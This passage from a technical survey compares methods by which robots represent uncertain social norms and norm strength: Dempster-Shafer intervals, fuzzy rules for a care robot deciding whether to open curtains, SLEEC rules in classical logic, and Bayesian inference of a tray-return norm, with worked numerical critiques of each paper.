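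"False" here means only that the evidence falls short of the threshold. With Karli at 0.85, "obligatory" is false as well, so the visitor reaches no verdict about shoes even though the evidence clearly favors one side. Olson proves that with any threshold above 0.5, two incompatible claims, such as "obligatory" and "forbidden", never both count as true. But like every fixed cut-off on belief, such a threshold ignores how bad a mistake would be.

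### Disagreement and ignorance

As with the two coins, the intervals distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. Suppose one Flarp tells the visitor that shoes are obligatory and another says they are not. If both have a reliability of 0.9, the interval for "obligatory" is [0.47, 0.53]. If both have a reliability of 0.1, perhaps because they were joking with friends, it is [0.09, 0.91]. The visitor should look for better informants if the interval is wide. The narrow interval means the community is probably divided, so he should expect some people to object whatever he does. Converting the intervals to true or false loses this difference, because both average 0.5 and "obligatory" counts as false in both cases.

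The encoding, however, recognizes a divided community only when the camps balance. Olson's premise that a member's belief is the group's belief does not allow for a group in which 51 people think one thing and 49 another. If all 100 speak, each with a reliability of 0.9, Dempster's rule treats their two answers as exclusive and works out which is correct. Each speaker multiplies the odds by about ten, so a majority of two produces odds of about 100 to 1, and the belief that shoes are obligatory is 0.99. Given the same 100 responses as yes-or-no answers, the 2017 algorithm would settle near 0.51, because it estimates agreement, whereas Dempster's rule resolves existence doubt on the assumption that there is one norm to find.

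Olson and Forbus gave an example of a divided community using their earlier system, which assigned every remark a fixed mass of 0.9. Five sources comment on eating on the bus. Two treat it as optional, two forbid it and one tells the listener to do it. "Optional" and "impermissible" each end up at [0.47, 0.48], which represents the tie well. But if a sixth source said that eating was fine, "optional" would rise to 0.90 and pass the same 0.9 threshold, although only half of the six had called it optional. The conflict between the sources would be 0.999, which clearly indicates a split community, but normalising removes it from the result.

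Olson recognizes part of this problem. His method predicts that Flarps the visitor has never met share the view of those the visitor has met, which he calls a potential for prejudice. He suggests requiring a remark from every member of a group before drawing a conclusion about the group. One Flarp could also skew the evidence by repeating himself on different days, so Olson considers counting only each person's most recent remark.

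### Why Olson avoids priors

Olson rejects two ordinary uses of probability. One is to count remarks, so that 50 claims of "wrong" in 100 would mean that half of the Flarps think it wrong. Olson objects that this treats what people say as what they believe, when people sometimes say what those around them want to hear. For example, a meat-eater who feels no remorse might tell a table of vegans that eating animals is wrong.

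Bayesian updating can allow for insincerity, but it needs a prior for each answer and a probability of each remark given each answer. Olson argues that nobody can observe other people's beliefs well enough to supply these figures, and that spreading the prior evenly is too strong an assumption. He also objects to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. If the evidence gives a probability of one third that Demarcus thinks shoes are obligatory, the probability that he doesn't must be two thirds, even if nothing else supports that.

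The shoe example shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose Karli's remark is ten times as likely if shoes are not obligatory, and Demarcus's order is 1 / 0.7 times as likely if they are, which matches their reliabilities. A visitor who starts with one third on each of the three answers has prior odds of 2 to 1 that shoes are not obligatory. The remarks raise these to 2 × 10 × 0.7 = 14 to 1, a probability of 0.933. A visitor who starts with even odds between "obligatory" and "not obligatory" reaches 7 to 1, or 0.875. Both priors are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but they lead to probabilities on opposite sides of 0.9.

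Belief functions avoid this choice by assigning a probability to whether the speaker is being honest, a related question that the listener may be able to answer. This is an advantage when nobody has data on a community. But the conclusion still depends on guesswork, because changing Karli's reliability from 0.9 to 0.85 reversed it, just as changing the prior did. A Bayesian could also reply that a robot that has visited many towns has a sensible prior, since it knows how often towns require shoes.

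### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected that discarding the conflict can produce absurd results. His argument applies to the shoe example. Suppose the visitor assigns 0.99 to "obligatory" and 0.01 to "optional" based on one islander's words, and 0.99 to "forbidden" and 0.01 to "optional" based on another's. The two assignments share only "optional", with a product of 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales 0.0001 to 1. The visitor becomes certain that shoes are optional, even though each islander's words gave that answer a weight of only 0.01.

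A related fault is that a fully trusted speaker overrides everybody who disagrees. If Karli's reliability were 1, the belief that shoes are not obligatory would be 1 whatever Demarcus said. If he too were fully trusted, the rule would have to divide by zero. Olson requires that no speaker override another like this, so he sets aside a small doubt whenever a remark leaves no mass uncommitted. With a doubt of 0.1, each islander's masses shrink to 0.891 and 0.009, and 0.1 goes to the full set. "Obligatory" and "forbidden" then come out at [0.47, 0.52] each, and "optional" has a belief of only 0.01, which is a sensible description of two confident people who flatly disagree.

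Because the repair applies only when the uncommitted mass is exactly zero, it can give a less trusted speaker more weight than a fully trusted one. With a doubt of 0.1, a speaker whom the visitor trusts completely is reduced to 0.9, while one whom he trusts at 0.99 stays at 0.99. Setting a maximum reliability for everyone would prevent this.

Olson also changes how Dempster's rule treats repetition. Combining Karli's remark with itself under the original rule would raise its mass from 0.9 to 0.99, so the visitor could become surer just by thinking about it twice. Olson's version tracks which remarks a result already includes and ignores duplicates, but it still treats two people passing on the same rumour as independent witnesses.

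### A mild rule has no place in the frame

The three answers, like the categories in the earlier system, have no degrees. Suppose Karli had said that wearing shoes indoors is a bit rude. The visitor could put 0.9 on "forbidden", but he would do the same if she had said never to wear them. He could put it on "optional", but then he would no longer represent any rule against shoes. Putting it on {optional, forbidden} would mean that one of the two holds and he doesn't know which, although Karli was clear.

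The remaining option is to put a smaller mass on "forbidden", say 0.3. In this encoding, a low mass means that the speaker may not be sincere, so belief in "forbidden" rises as more speakers agree. After five people independently call shoes a bit rude, that belief is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, the average is 0.92 and the ban counts as true. The library robot made the same error when it took polite confirmations of a courtesy as evidence of a strict ban.

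When Olson and Forbus's system translates a sentence, it maps "ought to", "should" and "must" to obligatory, and "should not", "must not" and "cannot" to impermissible. "You should not" is often a weaker demand than "you must not", and the system drops that difference before it calculates anything.

As with the library's rule against talking, the intervals can cover strength if each degree is a separate answer, here required, encouraged, optional, frowned upon and forbidden. Suppose one islander says people don't wear shoes in here, which puts 0.9 on {frowned upon, forbidden}. Another says wearing them is a bit rude, which puts 0.8 on "frowned upon" alone. The two remarks don't conflict, and Dempster's rule gives [0.8, 1] for "frowned upon" and [0, 0.2] for "forbidden". However, the rule doesn't take the order of the answers into account, so "frowned upon" conflicts with "forbidden" as much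 as "required" does, even though the first two nearly agree.

### Remarks that mean more than their words

A learner also has to work out what a speaker meant. When a host says "you don't have to wear shoes", she may be politely asking her guest to take them off. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, taught a computer conventions like this, for example that "Can you get some noodles?" is usually a request. They first asked 163 people online what a speaker might mean by various sentences. Then, in a laboratory, 37 others imagined being in a restaurant or at a friend's house, as a waiter or not, and chose every meaning that fitted each of five sentences. The 2017 algorithm turned the choices into intervals.

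The resulting numbers measure how many people accept an interpretation. For a waiter who hears the noodle question, 83.8% of participants accepted "the speaker wants me to get them some noodles", which gave an interval of [0.572, 0.840]. Two other interpretations each had 27% support, but their intervals were [0.194, 0.461] and [0.024, 0.291], presumably because the algorithm gives more weight to later answers. The intervals do not measure how rude it would be for the waiter to answer "yes, I can" and walk away.

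Wen and colleagues then kept only the norms whose interval had a centre above a threshold. At 0.5 they kept 115 norms, and at 0.81 they kept 6. Fewer answers make an interval wider, so the higher threshold works against specific norms. With about 37 answers, the intervals are roughly 0.27 wide. The norms that specify both the place and the listener's job had only 17 to 20 answers each, so their intervals would be about 0.5 wide. Even if everyone agreed, the centre could hardly exceed 0.75, so no such norm could pass at 0.81, and none of the six that did specifies both. The threshold can therefore reject a norm for lack of data as well as for lack of agreement, and a waiter robot would lose the rules that best fit its own restaurant.

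### Learned norms as a guide to action

Olson intends the method for predicting what people believe and for arguing with them when they are wrong. He warns against letting a machine adopt whatever it learns this way, because if the Flarps approved of murder, the machine would too. He cites Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and became so racist and misogynistic that Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

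His remedy is to put a short list of fixed moral rules above the learned ones. He implements this in an existing reasoning system and tests it on 109 actions from research on moral development. Of these, 34 are moral matters, such as hitting someone, and 75 are conventions, such as eating with your fingers. When the testimony matched ordinary norms, the system learned all 109 correctly. In an "Inverted World", every verdict was reversed, so the testimony made hitting people obligatory. Without the fixed rules, the system got none of the 34 moral cases right. With seven fixed rules, it got 28 right and still adopted 74 of the 75 reversed conventions.

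The perfect score in the ordinary condition is weaker evidence for the intervals than it looks. Olson gave every remark a reliability of 0.9, so one uncontradicted remark produces the interval [0.9, 1], whose average of 0.95 leads to a verdict of true. The test didn't include speakers of differing honesty, which the method was designed to handle.

The six moral failures all involved duties to help. A prohibition covers its special cases, so a rule against harming people also forbids hitting them. A duty doesn't cover all of its special cases, since someone can help others without helping a particular injured person. The fixed rule "help others" therefore couldn't override testimony that helping the injured was wrong. Olson suggests using more specific duties, or reasoning about the harm that follows when nobody helps.

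The fixed rules have no degrees either. The system refused to adopt only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which its knowledge base linked to harm and so prohibited as absolutely as violence. Olson also notes that a system following such rules would rebuke a surgeon for cutting into a patient during a life-saving operation, and he mentions ranking degrees of harm as one way to settle these conflicts. The psychological questionnaire behind his test covers how serious each violation is, whether the act is permissible and whether an authority could permit it. Seriousness is its closest measure to norm strength, but Olson's experiment covers only permissibility, authority and the reason for each verdict.

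## A care robot decides about the curtains with fuzzy rules

A care robot often has the opposite problem from Olson's visitor, who knows what shoes are and doubts only what the Flarps think about them. The nursing home's rule is settled, but it contains vague terms such as "undressed" and "highly distressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic to let a robot apply such a rule.

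Their example comes from Townsend and colleagues, who in 2022 proposed a method for turning general principles, such as privacy, into rules that fit what a particular robot can do. They call the results SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The curtains rule has a default and two exceptions:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them,
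- unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and tells her why,
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Assadi and Inverardi replace "unless", whose logical meaning is disputed, with an if-then-else form. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. Otherwise, if she is not highly distressed, it leaves them closed. Otherwise, it opens them. This version omits the explanation to the user, which a designer would have to add back.

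Their general template turns "when X then A, unless Y in which case B" into "if X then A, else if Y then B". This fails if X is the user's request, because the robot then opens the curtains on every request and never reaches the exception. The curtains version works only because its X is "the user is dressed".

### Scoring clothes

The user gives each type of clothing a score for how far it makes her dressed, and sets a threshold, here 0.8.

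| Clothing | Score |
|---|---|
| Dress | 1 |
| Sleepwear, such as a nightgown or robe | 0.8 |
| Bottoms, such as a skirt or trousers | 0.5 |
| Tops, such as a T-shirt or blouse | 0.4 |
| Socks, hat, belt or tie | 0.1 |
| Accessories, such as jewellery | 0 |

Assadi and Inverardi argue that the overall degree should be the highest score among the garments, since a second pair of socks doesn't make someone more dressed. But under this rule, a user in a T-shirt and a skirt gets 0.5 and counts as undressed, and only someone wearing a dress or sleepwear can count as dressed.

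Assadi and Inverardi's formula for the dressing score instead adds the best score from each group of garments. The T-shirt and skirt then get 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. The sum fits the ordinary meaning of "dressed" better, because a top and a skirt cover different parts of the body. However, they argue for the other rule, and whether the curtains open depends on which one a programmer chooses.

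The paper's step-by-step algorithm also adds scores but skips any value it has already counted. If another user scores tops and bottoms at 0.45 each, the algorithm counts 0.45 only once and classifies her as undressed when she is wearing a shirt and trousers.

Whichever method the robot uses, it then reduces the result to 1 for dressed or 0 for undressed. It therefore treats both a woman in a skirt and socks (0.6) and a woman wearing nothing (0) as undressed.

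### Scoring distress

The robot judges distress from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It rates the degree to which each reading is low, medium and high, and the degree to which the user is young, middle-aged and old. By the published formulas, a 40-year-old is middle-aged to degree 0.29 and young to degree 0.10.

Fuzzy rules connect these categories to a level of distress. Under one rule, the user's distress is high if she is old and her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature are all high. Assadi and Inverardi count 3⁵ = 243 possible rules, but that figure counts each combination of inputs three times, once for each possible conclusion. The algorithm needs only one conclusion for each of the 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and somebody with medical knowledge has to supply it.

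The weight of a rule is the smallest of the four degrees to which its conditions hold. Low, medium and high distress have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the score is their weighted average:

distress = sum of (weight × value) / sum of weights

Suppose one rule outputs medium distress with weight 0.22 and another outputs high distress with weight 0.18. The score is (0.22 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.8) / 0.40 = 0.635.

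The case study also gives a score of 0.635, though Assadi and Inverardi leave out the readings and arithmetic behind it. They set the threshold for high distress at 0.6 because, they say, high distress dominates above it. The score is over the threshold, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. In the example with weights 0.22 and 0.18, however, 55% of the weight is on medium distress, and by this formula high distress outweighs medium only above 0.65. Their diagram compares areas under curves, which can give different shares, but 0.635 is close enough to 0.65 for the choice of method to matter.

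The definition of "high" also needs checking. Citing Harvard Health Publishing, Assadi and Inverardi call a heart rate of 90 to 153 medium and one above 180 high for a 40-year-old. But 180 is the usual estimate of the maximum heart rate at that age, and 90 to 153 is 50% to 85% of it, the range usually recommended for exercise. A patient lying in bed with a heart rate of 150 would therefore count as medium. Taking more readings wouldn't correct this, because the definition itself is wrong.

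### What the numbers grade

All these degrees apply to the rule's conditions. Assadi and Inverardi treat the action as all-or-nothing, so the robot either opens the curtains or leaves them closed. The numbers therefore measure degree of fit (how dressed and how distressed the user is), not how strongly anyone demands that the robot protect her privacy.

Suppose two users give their clothes the same scores, but one would be slightly embarrassed if a passer-by saw her undressed and the other would feel seriously wronged. The robot treats them the same way. The second user could raise her clothing threshold to 0.9, but that would only change which outfits count as being dressed. It wouldn't make the robot more reluctant to expose her when she is both undressed and distressed.

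The distress threshold of 0.6 settles that conflict. Assadi and Inverardi derive it from the shape of the distress curves, not from any judgement about privacy. The robot only checks whether distress exceeds this fixed number, although the paper describes the method as dynamically balancing the competing considerations. The robot opens the curtains at 0.61 and does not at 0.59, whether the woman is wearing nothing or a skirt and socks.

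Assadi and Inverardi call a garment's score the degree of possibility that the user is dressed. This term is easy to misread because in possibility theory such a degree normally expresses uncertainty, as when someone who knows only that Mary is young guesses her age. Here the robot can see the clothes, so the score expresses only how well they match the description "dressed".

They also argue that possibility suits the "strength or applicability" of ethical rules. But these are separate quantities, since a weak rule can be more certain to apply than a strong one. Elsewhere they recommend fuzzy logic both for partial truth and for uncertainty in human decisions. A reader could take 0.5 to mean any of these, although the algorithms calculate only fit.

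Their argument against probability has a similar flaw. They correctly note that in winter a user is more likely to wear socks than a sundress, yet only the sundress makes her fully dressed. But the probability is about what she is likely to put on, while the score is about whether it amounts to being dressed. The example gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other for either question.

### Moderate distress or a chance of extreme distress

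Suppose an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, and the robot has stored 0.5 for her distress. In one case, the sensors work and she is moderately distressed. In another, a heart-rate strap may have slipped, and she is equally likely to be calm (0.2) or extremely distressed (0.8, the highest score the algorithm can return), which also averages 0.5. The robot leaves the curtains closed in both cases because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.6.

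To compare the options, suppose that leaving the curtains closed for a highly distressed user causes 10 units of harm, and that exposing an undressed user who is not highly distressed causes 4. A second reading reveals her true state, but the delay causes 0.5 units of harm.

| Action | Average harm if distress is known to be moderate | Average harm if calm and extreme distress are equally likely |
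|---|---|---|
| Leave the curtains closed | 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Open them | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Take a second reading, then follow the rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the moderately distressed user, the robot should leave the curtains closed without checking further. For the user with the doubtful strap, it should take another reading, or ask her how she feels if she can answer. If it can do neither, it should open the curtains. A robot that stores only the 0.5 can't choose correctly for both users.

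The fuzzy rules can also create the ambiguity. If a faulty strap reports a heart rate of 200 while the other signs are normal, the rule for that combination may well output medium distress, just as it would for a moderately distressed patient. A designer could prevent this by keeping the fuzzy score but storing a probability for each value it might have, so that the robot compares 0.2 and 0.8 with the threshold separately instead of averaging them first.

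### What fuzzy degrees do well

Fuzzy degrees are a reasonable tool for vague terms such as "highly distressed". If the designer set a sharp cutoff for each sign of distress, a change of one heartbeat a minute could reverse the decision. In the fuzzy version, that change shifts the score only a little, and the only sharp cutoff applies to the combined score.

Nurses can also read and correct rules written in terms such as "high blood pressure". Because each user scores her own clothes, the robot can respect different ideas of what counts as being dressed, including cultural ones.

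The benefit would be greater if the action also had degrees. Fuzzy controllers often turn a graded input into a graded output, such as the speed of a fan. If the user's distress score were 0.55, a care robot could open the curtains a little way or offer the user a dressing gown first. With only two actions, the robot behaves like one that applies ordinary rules to a measure of distress.

### Exceptions in true-or-false rules

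Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the curtains rule into classical logic, without degrees. On their reading of "unless", "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she isn't in Rome, but not that she stays away if she is, since she might join remotely. Adding "in which case" specifies what happens when the exception holds, so "A unless B, in which case C" means that if B is false then A holds, and if B is true then C holds.

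Applied twice, this definition turns the curtains rule into three statements:

- If the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, leave them closed and tell her why.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

Each statement specifies when the exceptions do or don't apply, so exactly one statement covers any request. "Dressed" and "highly distressed" are either true or false, so the robot's sensing software has to resolve any vagueness before the rule applies.

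Classical logic handles missing information quite well here. If the robot knows that the user is highly distressed but doesn't know whether she is dressed, it can still conclude that it should open the curtains, because that follows whether or not she is dressed. If it knows only that she is not highly distressed, it can't conclude whether to open them or leave them closed, and a designer could make the robot look again in that case.

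Troquard and colleagues also give versions of the rule in two logic programming languages, where any fact the robot has not recorded counts as false. In these versions, a robot that has not checked the user's clothes or distress treats her as undressed and calm, so it refuses her request and tells her she is undressed.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) describes a normalised form of SLEEC rules that also moves exceptions into the conditions. In one example, a robot must examine a patient within five minutes of meeting her, unless she is stressed, in which case it must not examine her for two minutes. The normalised form has one duty for stressed patients and another for patients who are not stressed. Its conditions can include numerical comparisons, such as "distress is above 0.6". Once software has calculated the scores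 for clothes and distress, a designer could therefore write Assadi and Inverardi's final decision in this language without fuzzy logic.

Software can also consult the exceptions while the robot works. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) do this in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* for a robot that guides patients with diabetes through their exercises. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she did too few repetitions, it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she is and what she would like. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

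The curtains robot could ask a question like this, but the exercise robot asks because encouragement has failed, not because a reading is uncertain. The exercise robot also applies its exceptions in a fixed order, so it checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient. By this rule alone, it would show the next exercise to a patient who had finished her repetitions but was in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe problems to the robot's other programming.

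The order of exceptions gives some information about norm strength. In the curtains rule, privacy overrides the user's request, and high distress overrides privacy. But a ranking doesn't show how much one consideration outweighs another.

### Fuzzy systems that store importance

Some fuzzy systems attach a separate number to each rule. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) study a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. They give each fuzzy rule a certainty factor, which they describe as the strength of the belief in the rule. Here "strength" means confidence, not norm strength.

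If a patient's illness is severe to degree 0.9 and her mental state is bad to degree 0.8, the rule's conditions hold to the lower degree, 0.8. Multiplying this by the rule's certainty of 0.9 gives a high risk to degree 0.72. A patient who meets the conditions to degree 0.9 under a rule with certainty 0.8 would also get 0.72. The designer should review the less certain rule, but can't tell from the product alone which rule produced it.

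*ff4ERA*, a related framework by Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi (2025), does represent importance as a number. For the same refusal of medicine, it gives each ethical risk numbers for its magnitude, certainty and importance. The magnitude comes from fuzzy rules about the patient's state and the robot's behaviour, the certainty from experts' confidence in the inputs and rules, and the importance from an expert who compares the risks in pairs.

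The expert in the example rates physical harm as about three times as important as a violation of autonomy and five times as important as a loss of trust, and autonomy as three times as important as trust. The framework uses ranges around these figures, but the calculation here uses only the middle values. For each risk, the framework multiplies the three comparisons, counting the risk's comparison with itself as 1, and takes the cube root of the product. This gives 2.47 for harm, 1 for autonomy and 0.41 for trust. The framework then rescales these numbers to add up to 1.

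| Risk | Magnitude (%) | Certainty | Importance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.64 | 31 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.26 | 4.2 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 3.6 |

The importance figure is much closer to norm strength than anything in the curtains system. A new blood-pressure reading could change the magnitude of physical harm, but only a change in the expert's values would change the importance of that harm.

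However, the final score loses this separation because it is a product, like the 0.2 that the library robot stored for both of its norms. If the certainty about physical harm fell to 0.085, the score for that harm would drop to 4.2, the same as for autonomy, but the robot would need to take another reading because the harm would be poorly supported. A robot that uses *ff4ERA* should therefore check the three figures before acting on the product.

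The importance weights are also limited as measures of norm strength. Because they add up to 1, two equal risks get 0.5 each, whether both are trivial or both are deadly. The weights represent experts' opinions, which may differ from what the community demands.

If there are several experts, the framework averages their comparisons, which can hide disagreement. Suppose one expert considers harm five times as important as trust, and another considers trust five times as important as harm. Their ratings of harm relative to trust are 5 and 0.2, which average to 2.6 in favour of harm. If the designer lists trust first, the same two opinions average to 2.6 in favour of trust.

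A weight for privacy would change the curtains decision. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) gives a general form for such decisions, in which each action satisfies each ethical dimension to some degree and each dimension has an importance weight. Suppose the robot uses a weighted average, with weights of 0.4 for privacy and 0.6 for health. Opening the curtains satisfies health fully and privacy to the degree that the user is dressed. Leaving them closed satisfies privacy fully and health to the degree 1 − distress. Opening is better when 0.6 × distress is greater than 0.4 × (1 − dressed).

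The robot would open the curtains for the woman wearing nothing only if her distress exceeded 0.67, but 0.27 would be enough for the woman in a skirt and socks. If privacy mattered more to the women and the two weights were equal, the limit for the woman in a skirt and socks would rise to 0.4, and the robot would not open the curtains for the woman wearing nothing, however distressed she was.

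## Inferring from behaviour whether a tray-return norm exists

A designer wrote the curtains rule into the care robot. A robot in an unfamiliar cafeteria has no such rule, and if nobody explains the local customs, it can only watch what diners do with their trays. Some carry them to a rack at the far end of the room, and others leave them on the table. From this the robot has to judge whether the cafeteria has a norm of returning trays and, if so, how strict it is. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people judge whether a norm exists.

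### Bailey, Casey and the tray

Their participants read about Bailey, who finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, sees this and can ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. A second story has the same structure but concerns a prohibition. Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

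Tan and Ong model the tray story with five yes-or-no variables: whether the norm exists, whether Bailey wants to return the tray, whether Casey wants it returned, whether Bailey returns it, and whether Casey asks. The norm affects everyone in the restaurant, but each desire belongs to one person.

An invented example shows why the desires need their own variables. Suppose a diner returns her tray with probability 0.95 if there is a norm and she likes tidying up, 0.7 if there is only the norm, 0.8 if she only likes tidying, and 0.1 if neither holds. The norm and the liking are independent, and each has probability 0.5. Seeing one diner return a tray raises the probability of the norm from 0.5 to 0.65. If the robot already knows that she likes tidying, the same act raises it only to 0.54, because she would probably have returned the tray anyway. If three strangers return their trays, the probability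 rises to 0.86, because a shared norm would explain all three returns, though the three could also all happen to like tidying.

Tan and Ong compared three theories that ordinary people might hold about norms. In the first, a norm affects both what people want and what they do. In the second, it affects only what they do, so desire and obligation are separate. In the third, it affects what people do only by changing what they want. They also tested two simpler models, one without the norm and one without the desires.

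They recruited 200 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and assigned each person to one of five groups for each story. Four groups supplied the models' inputs, such as how likely the norm was at the outset and how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if the norm existed but Bailey didn't want to. The fifth group judged how likely the norm and the desires were after each possible action. The table gives the correlation between each model's inferences and that group's average judgements.

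| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm affects actions only | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm affects actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires without a norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm without desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

People combined evidence from the two characters much as the models do. They thought the norm less likely when Bailey left the tray, and more likely again when Casey then asked Bailey to return it.

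The study is less decisive about which theory people hold. Tan and Ong prefer the first, because participants said that a norm would both change what Bailey wants and make returning the tray more likely whatever Bailey wants. The littering results support this, but for trays the first theory fits worst of the three and no better than the model without a norm. Tan and Ong suspect that participants differed too much in their assumptions. Each correlation also covers only a few averaged judgements, so the gap between 0.944 and 0.981 means little. Many participants were also sure of these familiar norms before anyone had acted, so seeing compliance could raise their estimates only slightly.

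The study asked "How likely do you think the following norm exists?", so it measures and models doubt about whether the norm exists. Tan and Ong write that norms may prescribe, recommend or prohibit, but their model gives the value "yes" to both a recommendation to return trays and a strict requirement to do so. The norm's strength can enter the model only indirectly, through the figures for how often people comply.

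### When six diners in ten comply

A robot that uses a yes-or-no norm has to assume a compliance rate. Suppose it assumes that 90% of diners return their trays where there is a norm and 50% where there isn't. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for the norm and sees 6 of 10 diners return their trays. The probability of these ten observations is 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ = 0.000053 with the norm and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.000977 without it. The posterior probability of the norm is therefore 0.000053 / (0.000053 + 0.000977), or about 0.05.

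If the cafeteria does have a norm, but a weak one that 60% of diners follow, more observations will make the robot more confident that there is none. After 60 of 100 diners have returned their trays, it puts the odds against a norm at about four trillion to one. Its two hypotheses fit equally well when about 73% of diners comply. In the long run, it will almost certainly record any norm with lower compliance as absent and any norm with higher compliance as present, so it learns only which side of 73% the compliance rate falls on, not whether a norm exists.

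Adding a third hypothesis, a weak norm with 60% compliance, removes the false certainty. The table starts from equal probabilities for all three.

| Hypothesis | Diners who comply | Probability of the ten observations | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong norm | 90% | 0.000053 | 0.02 |
| Weak norm | 60% | 0.001194 | 0.54 |
| No norm | 50% | 0.000977 | 0.44 |

The robot can now rule out a strong norm, but it can barely tell a weak norm from none. If the norm is weak, the robot needs to see about 150 diners on average before the odds in favour of a weak norm over none reach 20 to 1. It would need only about 8 to establish a strong norm to the same standard.

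Even 150 diners are enough only if the robot knows that half of them would return their trays without a norm. If the rack stands beside the exit, 60% might do so for convenience. A weak norm and no norm would then predict the same behaviour, and no number of diners could distinguish them. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), which Oren and Meneguzzi first presented in 2013, makes a similar point about its own method. The obligations it infers from what agents always do may be informal conventions, which the agents follow because they have no alternative or because doing so benefits them.

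A strict norm can also be mistaken for a weak one, for example if compliance is only 60% because the rack is a long walk away. Compliance depends on how much effort the act takes as well as on how much the community demands it, so a 60% rate does not by itself show that the norm is weak.

Simulations confirm that partial compliance can hide a norm. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) had a simulated robot arm clear blocks from a table under a hidden rule. The rule was to put a block in zone 2 if the previous move put a red block in zone 1, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3. An observer searched an unlimited set of possible rules, with a prior probability of 0.5 that there was no rule. Cranefield and Dhiman varied the share of runs in which the arm ignored the rule from 0 to 55% and gave the observer the true share. In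 some trials where the share was 25% or more, the observer rated "no rule" as more probable than the true rule. A robot that also had to estimate the share would presumably do worse.

### A probability placed exactly at zero

A robot can distinguish a weak norm from no norm by how people react to violations. Hardly anyone will comment on an abandoned tray if there is no norm, somebody occasionally will if the norm is weak, and somebody usually will if it is strict. A shout also suggests a stricter norm than a polite reminder does. Explicit statements can reveal both whether a norm exists and how strong it is. From "You don't have to, but it's appreciated", the robot can infer that returning trays is mildly encouraged.

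To use all this evidence, a robot can store a spike-and-slab probability distribution over the norm's strength s. Let q be the probability that the norm exists, and let f(s) be the distribution of its strength if it does. The spike-and-slab distribution puts probability 1 − q on s = 0 and spreads q over the positive strengths in proportion to f(s). The probability at zero represents the robot's doubt that the norm exists, and the shape of the rest represents what it knows about the norm's strength.

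The spike at zero is necessary because a robot that spread all its probability smoothly from 0 to 1 would give no probability to a strength of exactly zero. No evidence could then convince it that the norm doesn't exist, only that the norm is very weak.

In this form, the library's norm A has all its probability on one low strength, while norm B has a probability of 0.8 at zero strength and 0.2 at a high strength.

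Updating works as it did with three hypotheses. If L(s) is the probability of the observations at strength s, and M is the average of L(s) over f, the new probability that the norm exists is

q × M / [q × M + (1 − q) × L(0)]

The next table uses four positive strengths for simplicity. The robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to "no norm" and 0.125 to each strength. It then sees 6 of 10 diners comply and hears a bystander object to one of the four who don't. The rates of compliance and objection are assumptions.

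| Strength | Diners who comply | Chance that someone objects to a violation | At the start | After ten diners | After one objection in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no norm) | 50% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

After ten diners, the probability that a norm exists is 0.40, and its average strength if it exists is 0.44. After the objection, the probability rises to 0.75 because objections are rare without a norm. The average strength falls to 0.38 because three of the four violations passed without comment, which would be surprising if the norm were strict. A single number could not represent both changes. If nobody had objected, the probability of a norm would have fallen to 0.15.

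Suppose the bystander shouted, and shouts make up 10% of the objections where there is no norm and 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% at the four positive strengths. The probability of a norm then rises a little further, from 0.75 to 0.81, while the average strength rises much more, from 0.38 to 0.52. Whether people react is therefore mainly evidence about whether the norm exists, and the kind of reaction is mainly evidence about its strength, though each affects both estimates.

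### One probability for each of 68 norms

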